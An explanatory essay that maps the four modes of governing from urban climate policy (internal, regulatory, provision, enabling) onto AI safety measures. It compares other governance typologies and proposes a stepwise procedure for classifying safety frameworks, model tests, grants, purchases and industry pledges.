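# Classifying who governs AI safety and how: internal, regulatory, provision and enabling modes

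## What a mode of governing is, and where the four-part scheme comes from

A mode of governing is a way in which an actor shapes conduct, defined by whose conduct it shapes and by what means. The actor shaping the conduct is the governor and the actor whose conduct it shapes is the governed, though both may be the same organisation. Research on city climate policy distinguishes four modes. In the internal mode, an organisation governs its own conduct. In the regulatory mode, a public authority binds others by rules, licences, inspection and sanctions. In the provision mode, a governor supplies a service or resource. In the enabling mode, it persuades, convenes, advises or shares knowledge so that others act voluntarily. Rival schemes sort by the resource a government draws on, the force it applies or the actors who take part.

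AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including by preventing the release of dangerous models. Suppose a developer (a company that trains AI models) has just finished a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its engineers suspect the model could help an attacker break into a power company's network. There are at least four ways to keep that model off the market.

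In the internal mode, the developer governs itself. It runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do, focused here on dangerous capabilities. It compares the result with its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. If the model has reached a level for which the company lacks adequate safeguards, the company keeps it in-house. In the regulatory mode, a legislature can pass a statute that requires every developer to run such tests, forbids release above a certain level of danger, and empowers an agency to inspect developers and fine them.

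A public evaluator (a government body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute) can run the test itself and give the developer a finding that the company may have lacked the specialists to produce. If the developer then holds the model back, the mode is provision, because a service has changed the developer's conduct. In the enabling mode, an agency can write guidance on how to run a good test, bring developers together to compare their methods, and leave the rest to them.

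All four versions include a capability evaluation, so the technique does not determine the mode. The versions differ in what can happen when the developer dislikes the result. A developer following its own framework can rewrite that framework, while a developer subject to the statute faces a fine. A public evaluator without legal powers can do little more than report its findings, and the agency that wrote the guidance has no findings to report.

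Developers can also make promises together through self-regulation, in which a group of firms sets rules for its own members without legal compulsion. These rules cover more firms than one developer's internal mode does, but they apply only to members. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models while they run rather than during training, identifies who a voluntary body cannot reach: a provider that never joined, an operator that hosts a model on its own machines, and anyone who retrains a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are open to download.

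### Six town halls

The four modes originally described four jobs of a municipality. In *Local climate change policy in the United Kingdom and Germany*, Bulkeley and Kern (2004) compared Leicester, Kirklees and Southampton with Heidelberg, Munich and Frankfurt am Main to find out how the form of local government affects climate policy. They drew on documents, secondary literature and a case study of each city. There was good reason to expect a large effect, because German municipalities have constitutionally guaranteed autonomy and many owned their electricity and transport companies. Central government directed British councils more closely, and they had long since lost many of their services to private firms.

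On paper, these were two different kinds of local government, but in practice the six councils did much the same things. To show this, Bulkeley and Kern needed a way to classify what a council does rather than what the law entitles it to do. They named four roles. As consumer and model, a council manages its own buildings and vehicles and sets an example. As planner and regulator, it tells others where and how to build. As supplier and service provider, it runs energy, transport, waste or housing services. As enabler, it advises, promotes and brings people together. In a footnote, they refer the reader to publications of the Climate Alliance, a network of European cities, so they did not present the list as wholly their own. They then crossed the four roles with four sectors (energy, transport, planning and waste) and filled the grid with measures from both countries.

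Two years later Bulkeley and Kern (2006), in *Local Government and the Governing of Climate Change*, recast the roles as modes of governing. They argued that looking at modes rather than formal competencies reveals similarities between the two countries. The change matters for any later use of the scheme because a role belongs to an office, here the town hall, whereas a mode is a way of steering that anyone could in principle use.

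Kern and Alber, in *Governing Climate Change in Cities*, restate the definitions in the form most useful for applying them elsewhere, and add cases from other wealthy countries. Self-governing is a local government's capacity to govern its own activities, and relies on reorganisation, institutional innovation and strategic investment. In 2001, for instance, Heidelberg's council decided to spend 330,000 euros so that a quarter of the energy in municipal buildings would come from renewable sources. Governing through enabling means co-ordinating partnerships with private bodies and encouraging residents to take part, mainly through persuasion and positive incentives. Leicester, for example, sent an electric bus around local schools to give advice on energy.

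Governing by provision shapes practice by delivering services and resources. Munich's utility, a private company that the city owns, charges a premium on renewable electricity and pays it into a fund for projects such as solar panels. In 2004 the premium was 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the fund held about 2 million euros. Governing by regulation uses the traditional forms of authority, control and sanctions. Barcelona's 2000 ordinance required solar collectors for hot water, and around 40 municipalities in Catalonia and almost 30 elsewhere in Spain later adopted similar ordinances.

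The names of the modes have changed between publications, so the table lists them side by side. The measures in the last column all come from the energy sector.

| Mode | Role in the 2004 report by Bulkeley and Kern | Name in Kern and Alber | Energy measures that Kern and Alber list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Consumer and model | Self-governing | Buying green energy; combined heat and power in schools |
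| Regulatory | Planner and regulator | Governing by regulation | Ordinances on mandatory renewable energy; efficiency requirements in zoning |
| Provision | Supplier and service provider | Governing by provision | Energy service companies; grants for efficiency measures |
| Enabling | Enabler | Governing through enabling | Campaigns; advice to businesses and citizens |

As the names of the modes changed, some measures also moved from one mode to another. In 2004 Bulkeley and Kern classed grants for energy efficiency as enabling; Kern and Alber class them as provision. Infrastructure for alternative transport moved from the planner's role to the provider's. Sippel and Jenssen (2009), in *What about local climate governance?*, a review of more than 90 publications, summarise the 2006 article and give subsidies for green buildings as an example of enabling. The definitions allow money from a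 council to be treated as either a resource or encouragement. Bulkeley and Kern had warned from the beginning that the roles overlap. For example, a council that deals with the energy efficiency of new buildings partly directs architects and partly persuades them.

### What the councils did, and what they avoided

In both countries, most climate measures concerned the municipality's own operations, where councils needed nobody's permission. Munich's administration examined 1,000 of its buildings and found 3,000 measures that would save 1 million euros a year in total. Leicester's energy managers received consumption data every half hour, often enough to notice a tap left running overnight. Such work pays for itself, which largely explains why it was popular with councils short of money.

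It can also reduce only a small share of local emissions. Bulkeley and Kern report that a municipality's own energy use accounts for 1 to 5% of the carbon dioxide emissions in its area, and Sippel and Jenssen cite 2 to 5% for German cities. Kern and Alber give the same 1 to 5% for most countries but note that the share can be higher where cities own residential buildings, as in Austria and Sweden.

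To reach the rest, a council has to change what other people do, but the six cities seldom used the regulatory mode to do so. German municipalities rarely used the powers in their own statutes and byelaws, and British councils did not systematically use the opportunities that the planning system offered. The studies explain this somewhat differently. For the German cities, Bulkeley and Kern blamed problems within the administration more than outside resistance. Frankfurt's plan to make connection to the district heating network compulsory, for example, failed because departments could not co-ordinate, not because of energy suppliers or customers. Kern and Alber, who looked at more countries, describe councils that were unwilling to act against political, business and public opposition even where they had the power. Both explanations can be true, since the first concerns three German cities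 and the second a much wider set.

Cities rarely regulated, but that is poor evidence that regulation fails. Where they did regulate, the effects could be large. Kern and Alber report that traffic in central London fell by 21% in the five years after the congestion charge began in 2003.

Provision was shrinking for reasons that had little to do with climate policy. The European Union opened electricity markets to competition, and many German cities sold all or part of their utilities. Those cities lost most of their influence over how local power stations made electricity. Cities that kept their utilities appear to have done better on climate policy.

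Bulkeley and Kern concluded that a council has its greatest influence over others in the remaining role, enabling, and they saw municipalities in both countries moving towards a combination of housekeeping and enabling. They report the same finding in their 2006 article. A Climate Alliance questionnaire provides some support from outside the six cities. About 80 German municipalities answered it, and the projects they mentioned clustered in the same two roles.

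The evidence for praising enabling is limited. The best of it is a contrast among the three British councils. Leicester and Kirklees were active enablers and had many schemes running, while Southampton did little enabling and had few schemes, apart from an innovative district heating network. But Leicester and Kirklees had also attracted a wide range of outside funding, and Bulkeley and Kern describe how activity brings political support and money, which then pay for more activity. With only three councils, we can't tell which came first. The evidence is also mostly a record of projects, with no count of the tonnes of carbon dioxide that each role saved. Part of the shift to enabling also happened by default. German councils turned to persuasion when their budgets collapsed and they lost control of their utilities, which is evidence of what they could still afford but not much evidence of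 what worked best.

The choice of cities limits the findings further. Bulkeley and Kern picked the six because they were pioneers in local climate protection and because each belonged to more than one international network of municipalities. They acknowledge that other councils probably face greater difficulties. Sippel and Jenssen found the same bias towards advanced cities in the wider literature. The finding that councils hesitated to regulate probably still applies more widely, since ordinary councils with the same powers are unlikely to have been bolder than the pioneers. But the success of enabling in Leicester may not carry over to other cities, because it depended on committed officials and on funding that a less enthusiastic city might not have had.

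### From a city council to AI safety

Bulkeley and Kern built their scheme for one kind of governor, the city council. A council owns schools, writes planning rules, may hold shares in the local utility and can send a bus around to give advice. All four modes are at least partly open to it, so a researcher can sensibly study how it divides its effort among them. AI safety has no equivalent body. A developer can write a release rule but cannot legislate, a parliament can legislate but does not train frontier models, and a public evaluator may do neither. Many actors therefore produce the mix of modes between them, often without a plan. A study of Leicester could take the council as the governor, but classifying an AI safety measure has to start with identifying who is governing.

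Kern and Alber extend the scheme to national governments' dealings with cities. From least to most authoritative, the instruments are guidelines, awards and certification schemes, which count as enabling, then funding programmes such as Sweden's Climate Investment Programme, then binding rules. They also extend self-governing from a single council to collaboration between cities. Doing the same in AI would put an industry pact in the same category as a single developer's release rule. It seems better to keep them apart, because members of a pact can press one another to keep their word, while a company acting alone answers only to itself.

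*Who are you?*, by Elbehairy, Mora and Soe, is closer to the subject and examines the roles that municipal governments play in governing AI. It changes the technology being governed but keeps the municipal government as the governor. Applying the scheme to AI safety also requires changing who governs, and no published study appears to have done that with these four modes by name. The mapping is therefore new, and each step in it needs its own argument.

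The 1 to 5% figure measures how much of the problem a city council owns, and Kern and Alber's exception for Austria and Sweden shows that the share rises with ownership. The figure therefore doesn't show that self-governing is too small to matter in AI safety. Unless a law intervenes, a developer alone decides whether to release its own model, so the internal mode fully covers that decision but doesn't extend to competitors' models. The harm from releases also may not add up the way emissions do. A town that ignores climate policy adds a few tonnes to a global total, whereas one company that releases a sufficiently dangerous model could cause harm that the restraint of all the others does nothing to offset. Any case against relying on developers' own rules has to rest on grounds like these, or on how easily a company can change a rule it wrote for itself.

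## Choosing a scheme: what the main typologies sort by

The four modes form a typology, a set of categories for sorting cases. Governance researchers use many others. Some sort measures by the resource a government uses, others by how binding a rule is or by who takes part. Two researchers can therefore label the same measure differently while agreeing on the facts.

In *Modes of Governance* (2005), Treib, Bähr and Falkner sort the schemes themselves by whether they concern politics (the actors and their relations), polity (the institutions within which the actors work) or policy (the instruments they use). They also advise against the popular division of modes into "old" and "new", since a mode that is new in one field may be long established in another. Self-regulation by business, for instance, goes back to craft guilds that set professional standards centuries ago, as Steurer notes in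 *Disentangling governance* (2013).

### What a government has, and how hard it pushes

In 1983 Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorted policy instruments by the resource a government draws on. *Crowdsourcing* (2018), a study of crowdsourcing as a policy tool, defines his four resources. Nodality is the informational advantage of being at the centre of many networks. Authority is the legal power to command, regulate or delegate. Treasure is money, including the ability to tax. Organisation is the capacity to set up bodies and markets and to provide goods and services. A government uses nodality when it publishes a warning about an AI model, authority when it bans the model, treasure when it pays for safety research, and organisation when it employs engineers to test models.

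Hood also separated detectors, the tools a government uses to gather information, from effectors, those it uses to change what happens outside government. The distinction is useful in AI safety because much of the work is finding out what a model can do. A testing laboratory is a detector, and its findings prevent harm only if somebody acts on them.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) draws on Hood's resources to study AI policy. Evert Vedung and colleagues use a shorter list of carrots, sticks and sermons. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) matches sticks largely to authority, sermons mostly to nodality, and carrots to treasure and part of organisation.

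Knowing which resource a government uses tells us little about how much pressure it applies. Taxes and subsidies both come under treasure, but only taxes are compulsory. Steurer finds that governments use all four resources for persuasion. They publish monitoring data, set an example in their own offices, use their standing to support a cause and buy from companies whose practices they like. Even laws can be soft, and some on corporate social reporting carry no sanction for companies that ignore them.

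Treib and his co-authors built their four modes around this missing element. *In the eye of the stakeholder*, a study of forest policy, derives the modes from whether a legal provision is binding or non-binding and whether its implementation is rigid or flexible. Coercion is binding and rigid, like a detailed rule that punishes forest owners who destroy hiking trails. Framework regulation is binding but flexible, as in Sweden's Forestry Act, where parliament adopts binding goals and leaves designated agents some freedom in pursuing them. Voluntarism is non-binding and flexible, as in certification schemes where forest owners, companies and campaigners agree on the goals themselves. Targeting is non-binding but rigid and detailed.

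In AI safety, a statute that prescribed the exact tests for every model would be coercion. A statute that required each developer to write and follow a safety framework, but let the developer decide its contents, would be framework regulation. Both belong to the regulatory mode, so the four-mode scheme alone would not show this difference, even though it matters to developers. A detailed but optional test protocol would be targeting, and a general promise to test would be voluntarism.

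Fourie combines resource and pressure in a grid made for AI policy, with Hood's resources as columns and four levels of intervention as rows.

| Level | Nodality | Authority | Treasure | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Ethical charters, best-practice guides, awareness campaigns | National AI strategies, voluntary impact assessment templates | Pilot grants, innovation prizes, seed funding | Temporary task forces, advisory boards |
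| Steering | Voluntary transparency registries, public scorecards | Technical standards for co- or self-regulation, certification with soft enforcement | Tax credits, subsidies for compliance tools | Semi-independent oversight bodies, observatories on AI use |
| Compulsory | Mandatory impact assessments (hybrid) | Laws restricting harmful uses, mandatory impact assessments (hybrid) | Grants conditional on compliance, differentiated taxation | Permanent regulatory agencies, inspectorates |
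| Command | State-run risk dashboards, mandatory disclosure portals | Constitutional or treaty commitments, procurement rules (hybrid) | Procurement rules (hybrid), large-scale fiscal reallocation | State-owned AI infrastructure, in-house development of critical systems |

"Enabling" has a different meaning in each scheme. In this grid, it means a low level of force, which a government can apply with any of the four resources. In the four-mode scheme, it means governing through persuasion and advice. A best-practice guide is enabling in both senses, but other measures are not. Kern and Alber class grants as provision, while Fourie puts pilot grants in the enabling row. Kern and Alber count certification as enabling, while Fourie places it one level up, under steering. Adding up "enabling measures" from studies that use different senses therefore combines different things.

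The rows also differ in more than how much force the government uses. State-owned infrastructure appears at the level of command, but a university group that rents time on a public supercomputer is under no compulsion. The government's own involvement is what increases down that column. Fourie presents the grid as an illustration of the options open to policymakers once they have deliberated on an AI system's effects on society. The grid contains no evidence that measures in the lower rows work better.

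### Who takes part

The grid includes only measures that governments take. Steurer, who studied how businesses come to behave more responsibly towards society and the environment, sorts regulation by who does it. He distinguishes government, business and civil society, which includes campaign groups, consumers and local communities. Each can regulate alone, and they can combine in four ways, which makes seven types.

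| Who regulates | Type | One of Steurer's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Hard or soft governmental regulation | Taxes (hard); guidelines (soft) |
| Business | Self-regulation by a firm or an industry | Vinyl 2010, an agreement among European PVC associations |
| Civil society | Civil regulation | Rugmark, a label for carpets made without child labour |
| Government and business | Public co-regulation | Negotiated environmental agreements in the Netherlands |
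| Business and civil society | Private co-regulation | The Forest Stewardship Council's certification of wood |
| Government and civil society | Public co-management | Joint management of shared natural resources |
| All three | Tripartite co-regulation | The Kimberley Process for certifying diamonds |

Steurer uses "hybrid" only for arrangements that combine two of these types into something new. In enforced self-regulation, for example, a government requires firms to write their own rules and then oversees them. The statute on safety frameworks imagined above would be one case if a public body checked compliance. Regulation by information is another hybrid. The United States' Toxic Release Inventory requires companies to disclose their pollution, but the disclosure changes conduct only if customers or the companies themselves react to it. Steurer places meta-governance, in which someone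 tries to co-ordinate the different regulators, above all these types. He doubts that anyone has managed it on a large scale.

The international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use a similar scheme, a "governance triangle" with states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at the corners. A scheme run jointly by firms and NGOs lies between those two corners. The triangle shows each party's relative share in a scheme, which a list of seven types cannot. But its range is narrower, as Steurer points out, because it covers formal international standard-setting schemes and deliberately omits looser forms of steering such as consumer pressure.

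Susana Borrás and Jakob Edler, who study innovation policy, sort governance in their 2014 grid by whether the actor belongs to the state and whether it governs through hierarchy. State actors exercise command and control when they govern through hierarchy, and act as *primus inter pares*, first among equals, when they don't. Non-state actors without hierarchy practise self-regulation, and those with hierarchy form what Borrás and Edler call an oligopoly. This last cell deserves attention in AI because the regulatory mode covers only public authorities, and a cloud company whose contracts forbid certain uses of its machines binds its customers much as a regulator would.

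In 2020 Borrás and Edler added 13 roles that a state can play within the four cells. A state can keep watch as an observer, warner or watchdog. It can advance a technology as its initiator, promoter, facilitator or lead-user, and bring people into the discussion as a moderator or an enabler of societal engagement. The other roles are gatekeeper, guarantor, mitigator and opportunist. The list is good for describing an agency's daily work, but it contains no matching roles for companies.

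### What holds an arrangement together, and what it is for

Bednar and Henstra (2018), in *Applying a Typology of Governance Modes to Climate Change Adaptation*, sorted Canadian climate measures into hierarchy, market, network and community. These differ in what makes people act together, which is orders from above in a hierarchy, competition and bargaining in a market, and trust and co-operation in a network. In a community, local people deliberate and decide for themselves. Bednar and Henstra stress that the categories are ideal types, or simplified pure cases, and that real arrangements usually mix them.

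In *Policy instruments and modes of governance in environmental policies*, Bouwma, Gerritsen and colleagues (2015) use a related list of five modes: hierarchical, market, network, self- and knowledge governance. They add that any kind of actor can in principle use any of these modes. Hierarchy, for example, exists in companies as well as ministries.

John Braithwaite, Cary Coglianese and David Levi-Faur (2007) sort by function. For them, governing consists of providing, distributing and regulating, and regulating means steering events and behaviour. Their "regulating" is much wider than the regulatory mode, because it includes an agency persuading a company to run a safety test. Grants, which have no clear place in the four modes, fit clearly under "distributing".

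### One test under nine schemes

Suppose a public institute with no legal powers asks a developer for access to a new model, and the developer agrees. The institute's engineers find that the model can help an intruder break into a company network, and the institute publishes the result. The table shows how each scheme classifies this event.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the test falls | What it brings out | What it hides |
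|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four modes | Whose conduct changes, and by what means | Provision, with some enabling in the publication | The institute influences the developer through a service | What the government needed before it could offer the service |
| Hood | Government resource | Organisation for the test, nodality for the publication | The need for skilled staff and equipment | The developer's consent, which no government owns |
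| Treib and colleagues | Bindingness and leeway | Voluntarism | The developer could have refused | The tester is a public body |
| Fourie | Resource and level of intervention | Organisation and nodality, both at the steering level | Stronger versions of the same measure | Who controls access to the model |
| Steurer | Actors | Public co-regulation | Civil society has no part in the test | How the two sides divide control |
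| Abbott and Snidal | Each actor's share in a formal scheme | Between state and firm, if the test belongs to a standing international scheme | The balance between the parties | One-off and informal tests |
| Borrás and Edler | Actor and hierarchy | State as first among equals, in the role of warner | The state takes part without commanding | The company may have the stronger hand |
| Bednar and Henstra | What makes people act together | Network | The arrangement depends on trust | What happens when trust fails |
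| Braithwaite, Coglianese and Levi-Faur | Function | Providing the test, regulating through publication | Testing and steering are separate jobs | Who does either job |

Some of these placements are open to dispute even when the facts are clear, because the event has several parts and choosing a single label means giving one part priority. If the institute added a detailed list of recommended repairs, targeting would fit better than voluntarism. In Steurer's typology, the test is co-regulation because the two sides arrange it together, but a report the institute published on its own initiative, using only public information, would be soft governmental regulation.

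Changing one fact at a time shows what each scheme is sensitive to. If parliament makes the test compulsory and prescribes how to run it, the labels change from voluntarism to coercion and from first among equals to command and control. In Steurer's typology, the test becomes hard governmental regulation. Hood's scheme adds authority but keeps organisation and nodality, since the engineers still do the same work. Almost nothing changes in Braithwaite, Coglianese and Levi-Faur's scheme, so that scheme would be a poor choice for studying the new law's effect.

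If the test stays voluntary but a private laboratory runs it at the developer's expense, Hood's scheme and Fourie's grid no longer apply, because no government is involved. The test is still voluntarism under the scheme of Treib and colleagues. It would be self-regulation under both Steurer's scheme and that of Borrás and Edler, so these two reflect the move to a private laboratory, which matters to anyone worried that the company being examined pays the examiner.

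Finally, if the public institute keeps its finding confidential, most of the labels stay the same, and only schemes with a separate label for publication classify the case differently. Hood's nodality largely no longer applies, and the state's role in Borrás and Edler's list changes from warner to something closer to observer. Customers who rely on the model would probably care more about whether the finding is published than about the difference between a network and a hierarchy.

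### Is the state always at the centre?

The institute in the example can test the model only because the developer lets it. The developer holds the model and perhaps employs most of the people who understand it. A researcher who classifies the event by government resources would record the institute's contribution in detail and the developer's hardly at all. Critics say many of these schemes have this flaw, putting the state at the centre even where private firms have both the expertise and the technology to be governed.

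Much of the literature focuses on the state. Hood's resources belong to governments by definition, and all 13 roles in Borrás and Edler's list belong to the state. Bouwma and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards public bodies in research on policy instruments. They note that businesses use instruments too, but researchers don't normally call them policy instruments. Bednar and Henstra defend the focus on the state, whose role they treat as fundamental to every mode of governance because it keeps its monopoly on force whoever else takes part.

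The charge is true of Hood's scheme, but it matters little when the question is about government. A minister who wants to know what she can do needs a list of what governments can do. The same list is inadequate for describing a whole field. A count of AI safety measures by government resource would leave out a developer's decision to withhold a dangerous model, even if that decision prevented more harm that year than any public measure.

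Steurer complains more specifically that many typologies, including the work of Treib and his colleagues, recognise only state and non-state actors. His fullest example is a classification by Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse, which has five types of governing with government and only one without it. A company's code of conduct and a campaign against that company both fall into that one type, although they work against each other. The complaint has less force against the four modes of Treib and colleagues, which sort policies by how binding they are and how much leeway they leave, and need not identify who wrote them. *In the eye of the stakeholder* places certification by non-state groups under voluntarism, but that label doesn't show which groups they are.

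Actor-based schemes address this criticism by giving companies and civil society their own categories. In Steurer's typology, a developer regulates when it writes its own release policy, co-regulates when it arranges a test with a public institute, and is the target when customers or campaigners pressure it. The typology also covers pressure that doesn't rely on the law. Shell had legal permission to sink its Brent Spar oil platform in the North Sea but gave up the plan after campaigners mobilised the media and consumers. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) applies a similar idea, called smart regulation, to AI. Smart regulation enlists trading partners, commercial institutions, international organisations and civil society alongside government. On this view, an insurer that refused to cover an untested model would count as a regulator.

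The reply makes private governors visible, which answers most of the charge, but it doesn't make the state optional, as Steurer's own cases show. The PVC associations set up Vinyl 2010 in response to threats of legislation, and he reports that business self-regulation usually aims to ease or pre-empt other kinds of regulation. Self-regulation often depends on a firm legal environment to work. *The existential stakes of platform governance*, a review of research on online platforms, reports that firms largely prefer self-regulation because it is much cheaper for them than formal legislation, and that it often carries no legal consequences, which is a reason for caution about the private alternative. Bednar and Henstra are therefore right that the state's power to compel matters even when it stays in the background, but they go too far if they mean that a typology has to measure everyone by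 their distance from the state.

A list of actors also doesn't show which of them has more power. The label "public co-regulation" fits the institute's test whether the developer hands over the finished model for six weeks or an early version for two days. Steurer's business category includes both a frontier developer and a start-up that rents its model, and he admits that his three domains are far from uniform. To study power, a researcher has to ask who controls something the other side needs. In a voluntary test, the developer controls the model the institute needs. If the developer needed a public licence to sell that model, it would find the institute's request for access much harder to refuse.

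### Matching the scheme to the question

A sensible way to choose a scheme is to write down the question first, then pick the scheme whose labels would change if the answer changed. Treib and colleagues' scheme suits the question of whether a developer may refuse a test, because a legal duty moves the test out of the voluntarism category. The labels in Braithwaite, Coglianese and Levi-Faur's scheme would not change, though the scheme would work well for dividing an agency's work into running services, handing out money and steering others.

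Hood's resources suit a government that wants to know what it can do with its staff, money, information and legal powers. Fourie's grid adds how far the government would intervene. Steurer's typology helps identify who is making the rules and who has been left out, and the governance triangle does the same for formal international standards. Borrás and Edler's grid is better for asking whether a state commands or only takes part, and Bednar and Henstra's for asking why the parties co-operate. The four modes suit the question of whose conduct a measure changes and by what means.

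When a question has two parts, applying two schemes in turn is usually clearer than building one large grid that covers both. Levi-Faur has drawn up matrices with as many as 36 types of regulation, and Steurer objects that the basic types become hard to find in them. To classify who governs AI safety and how, one would first identify the governor with an actor-based scheme such as Steurer's, then assign the measure to a mode.

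## Assigning a measure to a mode

Four steps, taken in order, assign most AI safety measures to a mode.

1. Name the governor, the organisation that does the steering.
2. Name the governed, the organisation or people whose conduct the governor wants to change. If the two are the same organisation, the mode is internal.
3. If they differ, ask what follows when the governed refuses. If a public authority can impose a legal sanction, the mode is regulatory.
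4. If no authority can, ask what the governor does instead. If it supplies a service or resource, the mode is provision. If it only persuades, convenes or informs, the mode is enabling.

Refusing here means not doing what the governor wants, whether by breaking a rule, turning away a tester or declining money. A legal sanction is something an authority can impose without the other side's agreement, such as a fine or a ban on sales. Losing a grant is not a sanction in this sense, because nobody owed the applicant the money. Damages for breach of contract don't count either, because the company chose to sign the contract.

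A law that carries a sanction, such as a fine, is regulatory even if the authority has never used it, though the law may be weak. A statute with no sanction, like some of the laws on corporate social reporting that Steurer describes, usually counts as enabling. This is the procedure's most awkward result, and a researcher who cares more about legal form than about consequences could reasonably reject it.

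### Why the steps come in this order

The procedure is new, since Kern and Alber define the four modes without saying which to try first. They define self-governing by whose conduct changes, and the other three modes by the means the governor uses. A measure can therefore meet two definitions at once, so a rule is needed for which to apply first.

Kern and Alber's own examples suggest classifying a measure first by whose conduct it changes, and then by the means it uses. Some German councils let schools keep a share of the energy costs they save. Kern and Alber discuss this under self-governing because the schools belong to the councils, although by means alone it would be grouped with other payments as a financial incentive. When they turn to how national governments deal with cities, where the governor is steering somebody else, they drop self-governing and use only enabling, provision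 and regulation.

Asking about sanctions before services needs a separate defence, because a governor can supply a service and also force people to use it. In German district heating, for example, a city may own a share of the company that delivers the heat and also require builders to connect to the network. If we asked about services first, we would call this provision, but Bulkeley and Kern treat compulsory connection as part of the council's role as planner and regulator. They mention that councils traditionally used the same kind of rule to make residents use the public water supply instead of their own springs.

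The order biases the results towards regulation. If a public institute offered free tests to every developer and the law also required each developer to fill in one form, a researcher who classified the whole arrangement at once would have to call it regulatory. It is better to classify the smallest parts that the governed could refuse separately, which makes the form regulatory and the tests provision.

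### Safety frameworks and model tests

A safety framework that a developer writes and applies to its own models is internal, because the developer is both governor and governed. The framework is still internal if the company's safety team can overrule its product managers, since both answer to the same management.

Some frameworks also govern customers by restricting what they may do with a model. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the developer that trains a model from the deployer that runs it, the end user, and anyone who retrains it or builds a larger system around it. Any of them can be the governed party. If the developer cuts off a customer who breaks its terms, the customer loses a service but faces no legal sanction, so the mode is provision. This label does not reflect how much power the developer may have over a customer with no other supplier.

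If a law requires the framework, the law needs its own entry. Energy monitoring by British councils is a similar case. Leicester, Kirklees and Southampton had developed some monitoring of energy use in their own buildings before central government made it mandatory through national performance indicators. Bulkeley and Kern still discuss the monitoring under the council's role as consumer, which is sensible in a study of councils but leaves out central government's new role. In AI safety, the main interest is usually in who has begun to govern the activity, so the classification should show it.

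Each clause of a developer's framework counts as internal if the company could delete it without facing a sanction, and otherwise as regulatory. For example, a law might oblige developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leave the contents to them. The duties to have a framework and to follow the current version are then regulatory. The danger level at which the company withholds a model is still internal, because the company can change it whenever it likes. If parliament later fixes that level in the statute, it becomes regulatory too.

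Model testing is simpler. A public institute's test is provision if the developer may refuse it, and regulatory if refusal brings a fine.

In an intermediate case, the institute has no powers of its own, but a separate agency refuses to license untested models. The developer can turn the institute away, but then it can't sell its model. A measure is regulatory if any public authority can impose a sanction, so this one is regulatory, and its governor is the licensing agency. If the developer agrees to a test merely because it expects a licensing law in a few years, the mode is still provision.

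### Grants and purchases

Financial measures are the hardest to assign to a mode, partly because the sources classify them inconsistently. Kern and Alber name persuasion and positive incentives as the most important tools of enabling, but their table lists incentives and grants for energy efficiency under provision.

Later in their paper, Kern and Alber call national funding programmes positive incentives but still class them as provision, which mostly settles the matter. They also discuss the Covenant of Mayors, a European Commission scheme in which cities commit to cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 20% by 2020. The scheme rests on a voluntary agreement, but they think it goes beyond enabling because it includes funding. Awards and certification labels still count as enabling.

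This suggests classifying a measure as provision when the governor hands over money, equipment or staff time, and as enabling when it gives recognition. A cash prize for the best safety test would be provision, and a medal would be enabling. This distinction follows the definition of provision, which covers resources as well as services, but it departs from Bulkeley and Kern's 2004 table, which listed grants under enabling. Anyone comparing new results with older studies therefore has to reclassify the grants first.

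A research grant for AI safety is therefore provision, even if it comes with conditions. The Dutch government attached demanding conditions to its climate funding for municipalities. A council first had to undergo an assessment, then draw up a climate plan by a common method and carry it out. The scheme began in 2002 with about 36 million euros for five years and led to more than 250 municipal plans. Kern and Alber rightly class it as provision, because a council that disliked the conditions could do without the money. Likewise, a laboratory that refuses to share its results, as a grant requires, can do without the grant.

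Safety terms in a government purchase are harder to classify because the government is trying to change the conduct of two groups, its own officials and AI developers. When a ministry tells its officials to buy only AI models that have passed a certain test, the government is governing itself, and Kern and Alber accordingly put green procurement under self-governing. But they also observe that a city buys so much that a change in its purchasing can have a considerable effect on the local economy. A developer may run the test purely to win the sale. To the developer, the government is a customer offering money, which is provision, so the purchase needs an entry under each mode.

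Bulkeley and Kern's table supports a different classification for the supplier. Some German cities used land sale contracts to hold builders to stricter standards than state or federal law required. The table's "planner and regulator" category includes private contracts that guarantee a connection to efficient or renewable energy. This classification has some merit, because a builder who wants a particular plot can't buy it from anyone else.

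The procedure records whether the law compels someone to comply, but not whether they are financially able to refuse. A developer that sells mostly to one defence ministry would appear free to refuse that ministry's terms, though in practice it might not be. If a statute barred every developer that refused the terms from all public contracts, those developers would lose far more than one sale, and it would make sense to treat the exclusion as a sanction.

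### Pledges and forums

If officials persuade several developers to sign a pledge to test their models before release, the mode is enabling, because a company that declines faces no sanction and the officials provide only arguments and perhaps a meeting room. Kern and Alber classify a similar arrangement in Venice as enabling. The city signed agreements with several groups, including the glassblowing companies of Murano, to carry out joint energy projects. The steps a developer then takes to keep its pledge are a separate, internal measure.

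Officials who ask companies for a pledge often hint that a law will follow if they don't get one. This hint doesn't make the pledge regulatory, because the law doesn't exist yet and would probably bind companies whether or not they signed. But if an official warns that an existing agency will investigate any company that refuses to sign, the official is using legal power, and the mode is regulatory however politely the request is worded. If the government pays companies that sign, the payment is provision and the persuasion remains enabling.

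A forum in which rival developers meet is hard to classify, a problem that Kern and Alber left open. They describe city networks as a form of self-governing, in which cities work together horizontally, but a few lines later they write that transnational networks rely mainly on enabling. Both descriptions make sense once it is clear who is governing. When a network's staff pass one city's good idea on to the others, the network is governing by enabling, because it steers its members by informing them. When a member then changes how it heats its own offices, that city is governing itself.

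The same division works for rules that a group sets for its members. The Climate Alliance, for instance, requires its member cities to buy products made from certified timber. Each city's purchases belong to the internal mode. The Alliance's pressure on its members belongs to the enabling mode if a city that ignores the rule risks only embarrassment.

A forum of AI developers could go further and expel a member that released an untested model. If the expelled company lost something the forum supplied, such as warnings about new attacks, the mode would be provision. Neither label shows that the companies wrote the rule for themselves, which matters when judging how strict the rule is likely to be. Steurer's category of self-regulation is therefore worth recording next to the mode.

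### Can categories that overlap form a typology?

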